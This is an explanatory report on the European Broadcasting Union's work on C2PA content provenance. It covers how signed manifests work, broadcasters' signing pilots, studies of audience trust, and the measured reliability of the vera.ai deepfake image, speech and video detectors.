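# The European Broadcasting Union's work on content provenance, deepfake detection and verification

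## What is the EBU trying to do, and how does signed provenance work?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of more than a hundred public broadcasting organisations, most of them in Europe and around the Mediterranean. It was founded in 1950 and is based in Geneva. Its members include the BBC and France Télévisions, and broadcasters from further away, such as CBC/Radio-Canada, take part as associates. The public knows the EBU for the Eurovision Song Contest, but day to day its members use it to exchange news footage and sports coverage, and their engineers use it to agree on technical standards.

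That engineering tradition helps explain why the EBU has responded to AI-generated media partly with a technical standard. In August 2024 its Technical Committee, a group of senior technologists from member broadcasters, called for the industry to work together on C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin to photos, video and audio. The Technology & Innovation department runs a working group in which members share information about C2PA, and it has begun building the standard into News Pilot, a platform that pools and translates members' news (EBU, 2024). For IBC 2024, a broadcasting trade fair, the EBU prepared a demonstration with the BBC, the German broadcaster WDR, Adobe and others that carried signed records from camera to playout (EBU, 2024). Eurovision News, the EBU's news arm, runs the footage exchange and a network in which members check suspicious material together.

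### Catching fakes and vouching for originals

A newsroom that receives a doubtful clip can look for signs of forgery in it and can also check whether anyone it trusts has vouched for the file. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono et al., 2025) calls the first approach detection and the second authentication, and argues for using them together. All five authors work for the EBU, and they wrote the report for vera.ai, an EU-funded research project on AI tools for fact-checkers.

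Detection uses machine learning and forensic analysis to find traces of manipulation, and produces a warning when it finds them. It can work on a file regardless of who made it, so it is useful when a clip has no recorded history. Hoffmann and colleagues say detection is difficult because there is so much fake material, many alterations are subtle, and generation methods often improve faster than detectors.

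To authenticate its own material, a broadcaster signs it when making or publishing it, and anyone can later confirm the signature. Better image generators do not weaken this check, because it does not depend on how real the picture looks. But signing does not cover everything. An eyewitness's phone video may well reach the newsroom unsigned, and a forger has no reason to sign honestly. Signing reduces the amount of doubtful material, and newsrooms have to check the rest through detection and ordinary journalism.

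### How a file gets its signature

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in February 2021, according to C2PA's news archive. The initials also refer to the standard it publishes. The signed records are publicly called Content Credentials, and each signed entry in them is a manifest. Hoffmann and colleagues described version 2.2 of the specification, and the core mechanism has not changed since. C2PA (2026) has since issued version 2.3, which added live video and plain text, two gaps the EBU authors had listed. Its newest guidance already refers to version 2.4.

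Suppose a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the make of camera, the time, a thumbnail and perhaps the location. One assertion holds a cryptographic hash of the image data. C2PA calls it the hard binding because it ties the manifest to this file only. A standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding.

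A hash function turns data of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA2-256, one of the functions C2PA uses, gives 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing a single pixel flips about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second image with the same hash.

The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the results in a single structure, the claim. Last, it signs the claim with a private key. Leaving out some minor fields, and writing H for the hash function:

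- content hash: h = H(image data), which sits inside one of the assertions
- claim: C = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)], where a₁ to aₙ are the assertions
- signature: S = Sign(private key, C)

If someone changes a single pixel, H(image data) no longer equals h, and the check fails. A forger could replace h with the new value, but that alters an assertion, whose hash then no longer matches the claim. If the forger corrects the claim too, the signature fails, and nobody can fix it without the private key. The forger can discard the manifest and sign a new one, but only with a different key, so the file no longer names the original signer.

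The signer's name comes from an X.509 certificate that travels with the signature. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. A second outside service, the timestamp authority, adds its own signed record of when the signature existed. This stops a signer from backdating a manifest by resetting a clock. It also lets checkers accept the manifest after the certificate has expired, because they can see that it was signed while the certificate was valid.

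Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so checking software needs a trust list of the ones it accepts. The EBU report by Hoffmann and colleagues describes authorities that verify the real-world identity of content creators as well as products. Since version 2.0, however, C2PA has intended its own Trust List to cover only certificates for hardware and software. A match on that list shows that a recognised camera or program produced the manifest, but not which newsroom, if any, vouches for it. To identify the newsroom, a checker needs either another list, such as the one from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, or an add-on to the standard that records identity.

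To validate a file, a checker finds the latest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, and tests the claim's signature against the certificate. It checks the timestamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Then it rehashes the assertions, checks the records of any source material, and rehashes the content. A file can pass the signature and hash checks and still not be trusted, because the checker does not recognise the certificate's issuer. This happened with the EBU's own prototypes. The engineers signed them with test certificates, so the public verifier showed an orange warning on the results.

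### From photograph to finished video

When an editor adds a signed photo to a video, the editing program treats the photo as an ingredient. It immediately validates the photo's manifest, records the result, copies the manifest into the video's credentials and signs a new manifest for the whole video. Hoffmann and colleagues show this with a photograph from a Leica M11-P and Adobe Premiere Pro. The exported video's credentials led back to the Leica manifest.

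A later viewer cannot repeat the check on the photo, though, because the video does not contain the photo's original bytes to hash. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer and has viewers rely on the stored result of the first check, so they have to trust that the editing software carried it out properly.

C2PA also lets editors remove assertions from an ingredient's manifest, such as the location of a source at risk, but they must log the removal and may not remove the list of edits or the hard binding. Edits made in a program that does not support the standard leave a gap in the history. If someone crops a photo in such a program and signs the result elsewhere, C2PA treats the new signer as vouching for the crop.

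### Labels for AI-generated material

The same machinery carries AI labels. Each action in a manifest, such as creating, opening or editing a file, can have a field called digitalSourceType, and its value comes from a fixed vocabulary that IPTC maintains. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives these values:

| Value | When it applies |
|---|---|
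| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole item, without direct use of existing media as a primary input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the item |
| compositeSynthetic | The item mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

Because the label belongs to an action, one file can record both a human original and a later AI edit. The software can also mark which region of the picture an AI model changed and name the model. In an audio example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a video editor uses an AI tool to stretch a clip by a few seconds. The exported file labels the sound as an AI-assisted composite and records a single "edited" action, because the tool extended existing audio.

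Their image case is less clear-cut. They gave Adobe's Firefly generator a stock photo of Geneva on a sunny day and asked for lava, an erupting volcano and a plane crash. Firefly labelled the result trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the value for wholly generated work, but its credentials also recorded that an image had guided the structure. It is debatable whether a photo that sets the composition counts as a "primary input", and under C2PA's 2026 wording another tool might apply a different value. The newer guidance does let developers record prompts and reference images as inputs, which would make the choice of label matter less.

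All of this depends on the generator writing the label. An AI image from a tool that does not support C2PA has no label.

### A photo of voters in Mexico

Hoffmann and colleagues describe an imaginary fact-checker, John, who receives a real photograph of people voting in Mexico City. He puts it through the public verifier, which shows valid credentials signed by CBC/Radio-Canada and a capture date of 2 June 2024. John still worries that someone has attached the picture to the wrong story. He opens the file with c2patool, a free command-line program, and finds a caption that the verifier had left out because it did not show publishers' custom assertions at the time. The caption places the voters in Mexico City on the day of the general election.

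The signature is dated 15 July 2024. It shows that whoever controls CBC/Radio-Canada's signing key signed this claim, and that neither the picture nor the signed statements have changed since. An independent timestamp would also establish the date of signing.

Everything else is CBC/Radio-Canada's own claim, including that a camera captured the photo, the capture date and the caption. The broadcaster did not take the photo, which is credited to Matias Delacroix of the Associated Press, and signed it on 15 July, 43 days after the election. The signature therefore gives no cryptographic evidence of what happened to the photo between its capture and that date. Hoffmann and colleagues rightly conclude that John can trust these claims if he trusts CBC/Radio-Canada, but their statement that he can rest assured the image is not synthetic is too strong without that condition. If the camera had signed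 the photo at capture, and every program that handled it afterwards had kept the manifest, John could have relied on the camera for the date and on the broadcaster only for the caption.

A manifest can also contain statements that the signer does not vouch for. Current versions split assertions into "created" ones, which C2PA attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which it does not. The signer is also not responsible for ordinary photo metadata. If a GPS position appears only in the file's standard EXIF data, the hash may protect it from later tampering, but the signer has not vouched that it was correct.

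### When a platform strips the record

Content Credentials are usually stored in the file as metadata, which a platform can delete on upload. The platform can also compress the picture again to save space. Viewers see no difference, but the bytes have changed, so the hard binding fails just as it would after a forgery. Sometimes a trace of the credentials survives, as in one of John's cases, where a leftover header points to a manifest, apparently from Adobe, that used to be in the file. The header is unsigned, so anyone could have added it.

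C2PA uses a soft binding to recover a lost manifest. This second link depends on what the picture looks like, so it can survive changes to the file's bytes. Under C2PA's specification for the lookup service, a checker uses the link to find the manifest in an online repository. There are two ways to make a soft binding.

A fingerprint is a compact code that software calculates from the pixels, frames or sound. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so an archive can fingerprint pictures it published years ago, as long as it stores the codes alongside the manifests. Similar pictures have similar codes, so a search can find a match, but it can also return a different picture that merely looks similar. John uses such a search on a cropped, unsigned picture of sharks swimming with a person. It returns a similar image with valid credentials from Adobe recording an AI edit in June 2023. He then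 compares the two by eye to check the match.

A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the image or sound. Someone has to embed it before publication, so it doesn't help with copies already in circulation. It can survive screenshots and even a photograph of a screen, and it points to one particular record rather than to anything that looks similar. IPTC explains that a watermark has too little room for rich provenance data, while metadata has enough room but is easier to remove.

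To test this, the EBU built a prototype service called find-my-c2pa. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrate it on a photograph of Lithuania's Independence Day celebrations. Before publication, the person preparing the image uses a watermarking algorithm called TrustMark to embed a short identifier in it. A database stores the image and its manifest under that identifier. The watermarked version gets a new manifest, which records the watermarking, names the algorithm and includes the photographer's original manifest as an ingredient.

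Later John receives a copy without any credentials and uploads it. The service runs one decoder after another until it finds a watermark. If there is none, it tells John. Otherwise, it looks up the watermark's identifier and returns the stored image with its manifest, which John can use to trace the image back to what the photographer signed.

The watermark in such a system holds roughly 40 to 100 bits, depending on the algorithm and the type of media. Forty bits are enough to number about a trillion pictures, but the watermark is too small for a manifest's standard 128-bit identifier or a 256-bit SHA2-256 hash, let alone a whole manifest with its certificate and thumbnail. The system therefore needs a database that links each watermark to its manifest. If the database is offline or its owner stops paying for it, the watermark can't be used to find the manifest.

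Recovery also gives weaker evidence than an intact signature. The manifest matches the stored image exactly but not the copy John uploaded, and C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. A forger could change a face and leave the watermark readable or, if the scheme is insecure, copy a watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake. John therefore still has to compare his copy with the stored image.

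### Limits in principle

Hoffmann and colleagues accept that credentials can go missing and that malicious people can sign things too. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 white paper based on a technical study of the specifications, is harsher. It calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses, including journalism. The EBU authors treat the open problems as work in progress, but some of the limits would remain even in a flawless implementation.

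Genuine footage will often lack a credential because signing is optional and credentials are easy to strip, so a missing credential does not prove that footage is fake. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and warns against judging a file on that basis alone. This also weakens the EBU report's claim that no adversary can impersonate a publisher that signs its work. An adversary cannot forge the publisher's signature, but can put the publisher's logo on an unsigned video and fool any viewer who does not expect a signature.

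A signed statement can be false even when the signer is honest. In March 2024, the BBC attached a signed fact-check to a video of people fleeing violence in Haiti. According to a correction in the fact-check's text, most of the gunfire on the soundtrack came from an older, unrelated video, and the BBC had since muted it. A signature on the uncorrected version would have been just as valid.

Signing inside the camera removes some of the reliance on people, but only while the camera's key stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any image as a camera original. Hoffmann and colleagues add that nobody must be able to feed in data between the lens and the signing system, since the camera would then sign a fake even if its key were secure. Forgeries made with a stolen key pass until the theft is discovered. The authority can then revoke the certificate, and trusted timestamps help checkers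 separate earlier signatures from later ones. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a deepfake shown on a good enough screen.

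## Which broadcasters sign their news, and does it raise trust?

Public broadcasters helped create C2PA. In 2019 the BBC's research department, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times set up Project Origin to find a technical way of showing where news comes from. A year later the group allied with the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and C2PA grew out of that alliance, according to *Media Provenance*, a 2024 conference paper by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues.

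In its August 2024 statement, the EBU's Technical Committee complained that the media industry had made no strong commitment or concerted effort against fakes. IBC's *EBU calls for industry collaboration on media authenticity standard C2PA* (2024) sets out the committee's four demands:

- The EBU should champion its members' needs in the bodies that govern provenance standards, and establish a unified approach.
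- Technology companies, publishers, distributors, regulators and international organisations should develop open standards such as C2PA together and put them into use.
- Vendors should support open standards so that their products work with one another.
- Public education campaigns should explain why provenance matters and how to assess a source.

The committee also invited specialists from member broadcasters to join a new expert group, C2PA Workflows. In January 2026 the committee approved a reorganisation that replaces five Strategic Programmes, and the many project groups under them, with three programmes and three focus groups. The outline in *tech-i* (2026), the EBU's technology magazine, does not mention C2PA Workflows, but some names and details may still change. The group may have closed, or it may continue inside one of the new programmes.

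### Demonstrations and pilots

The EBU meant its IBC 2024 demonstration partly to reveal gaps. One gap was that the streaming part worked for recorded video but not for live broadcasts. A year later, the EBU joined the BBC, Yle, RTÉ, ITV and others in an IBC project to develop open-source signing tools, according to IPTC.

News Pilot is closer to everyday use. The platform now attaches a signed manifest to each new image it publishes, with whatever provenance information the source supplied. Journalists can see these records. The EBU plans to extend them to audio and video, and to work out with members how to show them to the public. Each manifest also includes an opt-out from AI training. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that C2PA dropped its assertion for such opt-outs in version 2.0, so this part may need rethinking.

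The EBU is preparing similar records for EuroVOX, the transcription and translation tool built into News Pilot. A viewer could then find out which engine translated an interview and whether the dubbed voice is synthetic.

The BBC has signed material for the public since March 2024, but only selected items. It began with pictures and videos from the public, because these usually arrive unsigned and BBC Verify has to check them by hand anyway. Bevan and colleagues describe a plugin for the BBC's existing system that turns the journalists' findings into C2PA assertions using ClaimReview, an existing vocabulary for fact-checks. The BBC designed the plugin to add almost no work for journalists. Readers can open the findings in a drop-down panel below the picture, but the file's earlier history is still missing.

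A signing camera could supply some of that history, though newsrooms will still receive plenty of footage from other cameras. In September 2025 Sony announced that it and BBC Research & Development were taking their collaboration on provenance for images and video further (Sony, 2025). According to Kodera (小寺, 2026), Sony released the first camcorder to support C2PA, the PXW-Z300, the same year.

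### The bulletins that France Télévisions signs

France Télévisions has gone furthest, signing its 1pm and 8pm news bulletins every day since September 2025. IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to routinely sign its daily output. The work began as a six-month trial with Dalet, a media software company. The trial won the EBU's Technology & Innovation Award in June 2025 (EBU, 2025).

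Once the editors have approved a bulletin, the system collects information from the newsroom's software, such as the journalists' names and the sources of the footage, and writes it into a manifest. It then signs the video with France Télévisions' certificate. The player on franceinfo.fr validates the manifest and displays it to the viewer.

In *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*, Rat, who runs the broadcaster's technology lab, says that distribution and playback caused more trouble than signing. Some suppliers were not ready, including companies that advertised their involvement in C2PA. The engineers fell back on progressive download, in which the player fetches the bulletin as a single file. Most online video is streamed in short segments, and the team was still working with suppliers on that method in September 2025.

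France Télévisions has so far put its signed bulletins on a separate page of its site, where signatures add least because viewers already know who made the bulletins. It wants to sign all its news on digital platforms and social networks, where people more often see clips without knowing their source. It also hopes to include credentials from its footage suppliers. Until it does, the signature covers only the finished bulletin, and viewers have to trust the editors about the history of each shot.

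Rat also argues that public broadcasters need to act together to get a say in what a manifest should contain, because large technology companies want their own rules. The Technical Committee had made much the same demand a year earlier.

### Identifying the newsroom

Viewers also need to know that a certificate in the name of France Télévisions really belongs to France Télévisions. C2PA's list covers signing hardware and software, so IPTC and Project Origin created a separate list of verified news publishers. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were the first to take part, and Truepic issued the certificates. France Télévisions has since joined. IPTC wants any news organisation to be able to apply eventually, including non-members.

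The EBU and CBC/Radio-Canada have combined this list with C2PA's own in an open-source video player. The C2PA list helps the player check which tool produced the manifest, and the IPTC list adds the publisher's identity. The player won a 2026 technology innovation award from NAB, the American broadcasters' association. CBC/Radio-Canada tested it and integrated it into its newsroom workflows. Anyone can reuse the code, and an association called Security4Media will host further development.

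The EBU says the player shows viewers that content comes from "a credible, verified publisher". "Verified" is fair, but "credible" is an overstatement. According to Bevan and colleagues, IPTC's certificates confirm an organisation's identity and are not a judgement of its editorial position. An outlet with poor standards could qualify, and its signature would look the same as the BBC's.

### What still stands in the way

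France Télévisions' trouble with suppliers is common. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but Kodera reports that specialised news-editing programs do not, and a broadcaster's asset managers, video servers and encoders also have to preserve the provenance record. In Norway, Project Reynir aims to solve this nationally by bringing the public broadcaster NRK and commercial publishers together with software companies such as Vizrt. In 2024 it set a target of 80% implementation in Norwegian newsrooms by the end of 2026.

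Live streaming was one of the further gaps that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in July 2025. The specification now covers it, but products still have to add support for it. Sony and Reuters have since shown a workflow that brings signed live pictures to editors with a short delay. Traditional broadcasting is harder because the provenance record would have to survive over-the-air transmission and decoding in the television set. Japanese broadcasters cannot yet do this, according to Kodera.

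Broadcasters also exchange much of their professional video in the MXF format, which C2PA did not support in July 2025. The EBU offered to test C2PA with MXF once support was ready. Its members ARD and ZDF organise an annual "Plugfest", where companies test MXF files on one another's products. C2PA was on the programme in 2025 and again in Frankfurt on 3–5 November 2026.

Later that month SMPTE, the standards body for film and television engineering, published a report based on a survey of 127 industry professionals. The EBU helped prompt the study group that produced it. SMPTE wants MXF files to carry provenance without any change to the core MXF standard (Priestley, 2026, *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity*). It also wants the records to survive editing, format conversion and long-term archiving, and newsrooms to be able to remove details that would endanger a contributor.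 These are requirements for future standards, so full MXF support probably won't come soon.

Conflicts between C2PA versions have been a persistent problem. In mid-2025 the main open-source software supported version 1.4, while Truepic supported 2.1. In April 2026 *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reported that officially conforming checkers sometimes gave contradictory results for the same file, partly because manifests lacked information such as a version number. In one example, a photographer had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's checker still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

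The same study found that a signed picture from the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. That is a serious problem for broadcasters, whose archives go back decades. A trusted timestamp should prevent this failure, but only if the signer adds one and the checker handles it correctly.

C2PA has also been seeking recognition from ISO, the international standards organisation. ISO gave the project the number 22144 in November 2024, and its national members were voting in July 2025. The EBU authors expected approval in 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* still described C2PA as an industry effort rather than an international standard.

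The display of credentials on social platforms may matter most to audiences. Google, LinkedIn and TikTok have products that use C2PA, but most upload routes still strip the credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Even if every platform kept them, designers would not know how best to show them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists basic questions that still need research, including how people react to a feed in which only some items have provenance information.

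### Do people trust signed news more?

The most encouraging results come from a BBC trial with about 1,200 users. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 83% said they trusted content more after seeing its provenance information, and that 96% found the feature useful.

We cannot infer from these figures how the wider audience would react. The users chose to open the provenance panel and give feedback on it, so they are probably more interested in provenance than people who scroll past. They also judged their own change in trust, which is less reliable than comparing people who saw the panel with people who did not. 83% of them reported an increase in trust, but every increase could have been small.

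Before the live trial, Bevan and colleagues at the BBC had found a "primarily neutral impact on trust", with some signs of an increase, including among people who did not use the BBC. Without the panels, people trusted images from the public most, then stock photos, then editorial images, but with the panels they trusted all three equally.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports a much larger controlled test. In late 2024, the researchers showed news previews to 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw three previews from a widely trusted outlet in their country, such as BBC News or NRK, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no label below the picture, only a logo, or one of two panels. The shorter panel gave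 the source, date and location, and the fuller one added verification checks and a detailed edit history. The table gives the average change compared with no label, in points on seven-point scales.

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Transparency about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

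The trusted outlets scored about one point higher than the less trusted ones, so half a point is a noticeable gain. Less trusted outlets benefited slightly more. The logo alone made no difference in the United States. The full panel did best in all three countries, although 76% of the 200 people in an earlier BBC survey said they preferred a medium amount of information.

Real websites would probably see smaller effects. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the label and picture prominent, and most of the stories were about uncontroversial financial news. More seriously, the study contained no AI-generated pictures, so it could not test whether labels help people reject fakes. Trust rose even though the researchers made up some missing details and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants were responding to the words on the screen, so a forger who copied the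 panel's design could expect similar trust from anyone who did not check the signature.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that did include deceptive media. In it, 595 social media users in the United States and Britain saw an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the information often lowered trust and made people doubt deceptive items, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images or videos. Lower trust in deceptive media is a good result, but some participants also disbelieved honest media when the provenance information itself seemed unreliable. Everyone saw the plain feed first, so the order may explain part of the change. Even so, the finding suggests that an expired certificate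 or a faulty checker could make people trust a genuine news report less than if the broadcaster had never signed it.

Some supporters of provenance doubt that it can repair trust in news. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 28% of Americans expressed a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, a record low. They argue that trust also depends on an outlet's brand, its relationship with its customers, and people's emotions and temperament. They still call provenance necessary infrastructure because it makes digital content more transparent and easier to defend. The experiments fit this view fairly well. Detailed labels can help, but people who dislike the BBC may not believe a video even when they are sure it came from the BBC.

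The Ukrainian public broadcaster's experience of wartime disinformation, featured at a provenance summit hosted by the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union in Tokyo in October 2026, suggests a narrower use for signatures. People first hoped that C2PA signatures would help them spot fakes. In an account of the summit, Kodera argues that the pressing task is now to prove that real footage is real, because AI video has few visible flaws. A broadcaster can do that for a viewer who doubts a particular clip, even if signing never raises trust in the news as a whole.

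## What detection tools do EBU members have, and how reliable are they?

EBU members can check unsigned material with detectors, most of which came out of the vera.ai project. The project ran from September 2022 to autumn 2025 and had 14 partners, including the EBU and its German member Deutsche Welle (DW).

The EBU worked with DW to find out what journalists needed from the main detectors, which it did not build itself. They first held design workshops, then had journalists try the prototypes. *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) lists 52 participants in these trials. Testers for the whole project included journalists from the BBC, France Télévisions and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE. The EBU also developed algorithms for estimating audience and authorship, and trained members through workshops and video tutorials, according to its *And that's a wrap! Conclusion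 of the veraAI project*. It wrote a handbook on the legal and ethical obligations of those who develop or deploy AI fact-checking tools.

CERTH, a Greek research centre, and the University of Naples Federico II built the image detectors. CERTH also built the video detector, the German institute Fraunhofer IDMT built the speech detector, and the Slovak institute KInIT built a detector for machine-written text. DW worked on text and audio analysis. The French news agency AFP ran most of the reliability tests.

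### The plugin and the platform

One of the two ways journalists can reach the detectors is through the Verification Plugin, a free Chrome extension that AFP develops. It had 150,000 weekly users in September 2025, according to *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025). AFP reserves the plugin's advanced tools, including most of the AI detectors, for registered journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, partly to stop forgers from testing their fakes against them. About 1,400 people had this access in autumn 2025.

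Truly Media is a commercial platform that DW co-owns with the Greek company ATC. Teams use it to collect social media posts, divide up the checking and follow a shared checklist. It suits medium-sized and large newsrooms, and its customers include Reuters.

AFP planned to keep maintaining the plugin after the project. Media & Learning's undated article *vera.ai* describes the plugin as free, with around 20 tools, including a voice-clone detector. In the EBU's September 2025 list, however, only Truly Media had speech detection. Other tools may also have moved or changed since then.

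### Synthetic images

Image generators leave faint regularities in the pixels, and detectors learn to recognise these from examples. But if most of the fakes in the training set show fantasy scenes and most of the real pictures show streets, a detector may learn to spot fantasy scenes instead. *B-Free* (2025) explains how the Naples team tries to prevent this by making each training fake from a real picture, so that the two show the same thing and differ only in the traces of generation.

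The detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and AFP counts anything from 0.70 upwards as a detection. In summer 2025 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tested them on 1,346 fake and 1,345 real pictures. At AFP's threshold, the main detectors did as follows:

| Detector | Built by | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | Naples | 20% | 2% |
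| ITW RINE | CERTH | 53% | 3% |
| ITW SPAI | CERTH | 55% | 6% |
| B-Free, multi-generator version | Naples | 65% | 5% |
| B-Free, Stable Diffusion version | Naples | 66% | 14% |

The service also returned errors for 12.6% of requests to the Naples models and 4.3% of requests to CERTH's. One of the two datasets dates from 2024, and generators have improved a lot since then, so the detectors may well catch fewer fakes now.

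LDM, which missed four fakes in five, was the main image detector available to the plugin's registered users when the project ended. AFP was holding back the newer detectors while it investigated their false alarms, but Truly Media had already integrated them.

A low score from LDM is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real. In Viginum's test, 98% of the real pictures scored below the threshold, but so did 80% of the fakes. Fact-checkers have nonetheless used low scores as evidence that a picture is real. During the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photo of her Detroit rally. France 24's Observers team cited the plugin's result as a clue that the photo was probably not AI-generated. The photo was real, but one of the plugin's experimental detectors flagged it as fake, as did an American academic project,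 which took 24 hours to retract its finding.

Compression makes detection harder. Teyssou and colleagues found that the detectors did better on pictures straight from a generator than on copies from social networks. When AFP took fakes that the software had caught as JPEG files and converted them to WebP, a format common on websites, the scores fell, often below 0.70. The plugin partly works around this by storing pictures that score 0.70 or more, so that it can show the earlier result if someone later submits a degraded copy. It could also repeat an earlier false alarm this way.

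Detection tools perform unevenly on images from new generators. In 2023, testers had trouble detecting images from Adobe Firefly. In early 2025, LDM performed better than the other detectors on images from Grok 3, then a new generator.

The plugin also has filters that look for alterations to real photographs. Two of them detected that someone had pasted the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's face onto a picture of another man giving a Nazi salute, after older methods had found nothing conclusive. But all three of the new filters that AFP tried also flagged its genuine photo of the actor Gérard Depardieu, apparently because AFP had added its logo and the photographer's name. They did not flag similar pictures without these additions. The filters could also wrongly flag photos to which a broadcaster has added its logo.

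### Synthetic speech

Fraunhofer's speech detector, SFAT-Net, is trained both to tell synthetic speech from natural speech and to trace the voice's fundamental frequency (F0) and first two formants over time. F0 is the frequency at which the vocal folds vibrate, which we hear as pitch. Formants are other frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen. Learning to trace these features should make the detector rely on the voice rather than, for example, background noise.

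*Audio Transformer for Synthetic Speech Detection via Multi-Formant Analysis* (Cuccovillo, Gerhardt and Aichroth, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.932 on ASVspoof 2019, a standard test collection. This means the detector gives a randomly chosen fake recording a higher score than a randomly chosen real one about 93% of the time.

Truly Media shows a log-likelihood ratio for each short segment of a recording:

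LLR = log [ P(traces | synthetic speech) / P(traces | natural speech) ]

A positive log-likelihood ratio (LLR) means the traces are more typical of synthetic speech, and a negative LLR means they are more typical of natural speech. If the LLR is near zero, the tool can't distinguish between the two. The LLR is not the probability that the recording is fake, because that also depends on how likely a fake was before the test.

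Evaluators disagreed about how to display detection results. Journalists in the EBU and DW trials liked having a value for each segment and preferred blue to green for natural speech, because green suggested a clip was "good to go". AFP's evaluators wanted one overall score and traffic-light colours.

The tool did much worse on recordings from real fact-checks. In early 2025, AFP tested the tool's second version on 17 fakes and 10 genuine voices. It missed 13 of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of the genuine voices, so it flagged a larger share of real speech (40%) than of synthetic speech (24%). The samples were tiny, but Teyssou and colleagues reasonably concluded that the tool was not ready for release. They say Fraunhofer has since fixed some problems with the training material, but give no new error rates.

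Truly Media offers the detector anyway, and *Synthetic Speech Detection*, a Fraunhofer fact sheet from November 2025, directs journalists there. Eight people from the German broadcasters DW and ZDF tested it on the platform in mid-2025 and were divided on whether they would trust it. They also asked for transcripts and translations, because it is very hard to judge a voice in a language you don't understand.

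A newer research model, SFATNet-4, has the same trouble with unfamiliar recordings. Negroni, Cuccovillo and colleagues (2026) measure its equal error rate in *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling*. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the model misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags, and guessing would give 50%.

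| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean recordings from the collection used in training | 4.4% |
| Three other collections | 17–21% |
| Compressed recordings, best case (M4A) | 22% |
| Compressed recordings, worst case (MP3) | 41% |

The researchers deliberately trained the model without compressed or otherwise altered recordings, and they say it would need such training for real-world use. Truly Media may run a different version. Another result raises a question about the approach itself, because the model's designers had trained it to follow pitch and formants, but when it correctly identified synthetic speech, it relied mostly on moments when the vocal folds were not vibrating, such as pauses and "s" sounds.

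A speech detector cannot help when someone misleadingly cuts a real recording. Fraunhofer has a separate tool for this that finds passages two recordings share. AFP tested it on a video of Joe Biden that someone had trimmed to make him seem senile. The tool matched the clip to the White House original within seconds, while the earlier fact-check had involved a couple of hours of comparing footage by hand. But the user has to find the likely source first, and journalists in the EBU and DW trial said this took up much of the time they saved.

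### Manipulated faces in video

CERTH built its detector for face swaps and face reenactments. In a face swap, software puts one person's face on another person's body. In a reenactment, software keeps a person's face but makes it copy someone else's movements. A wholly generated video differs from both because no camera filmed the scene.

CERTH-ITI's *Model Card* (2023) describes an early version that cut the video into shots, found the faces, grouped them and gave each face a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of manipulation. The plugin moved to a newer model in August 2025 and now charts the result over the length of the video.

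At a fact-checking conference in Seoul in 2023, a speaker showed the detector failing on a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. The forger had altered the lips to match a new soundtrack, and CERTH's training data contained no videos altered in this way. For videos generated entirely by AI, fact-checkers have instead extracted still frames, looked for distorted faces and checked for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark.

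The detector also raises false alarms on blurred faces in the background. It flagged faces at a Kremlin ceremony and a Trump rally. In July 2025 it flagged two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza, while people online were accusing her of staging the scene. Nobody suspected a face swap, and AFP's evaluators advised their fact-checking editor not to use the result as proof. Teyssou and colleagues describe such cases but give no error rates for video, so we don't know how common they are.

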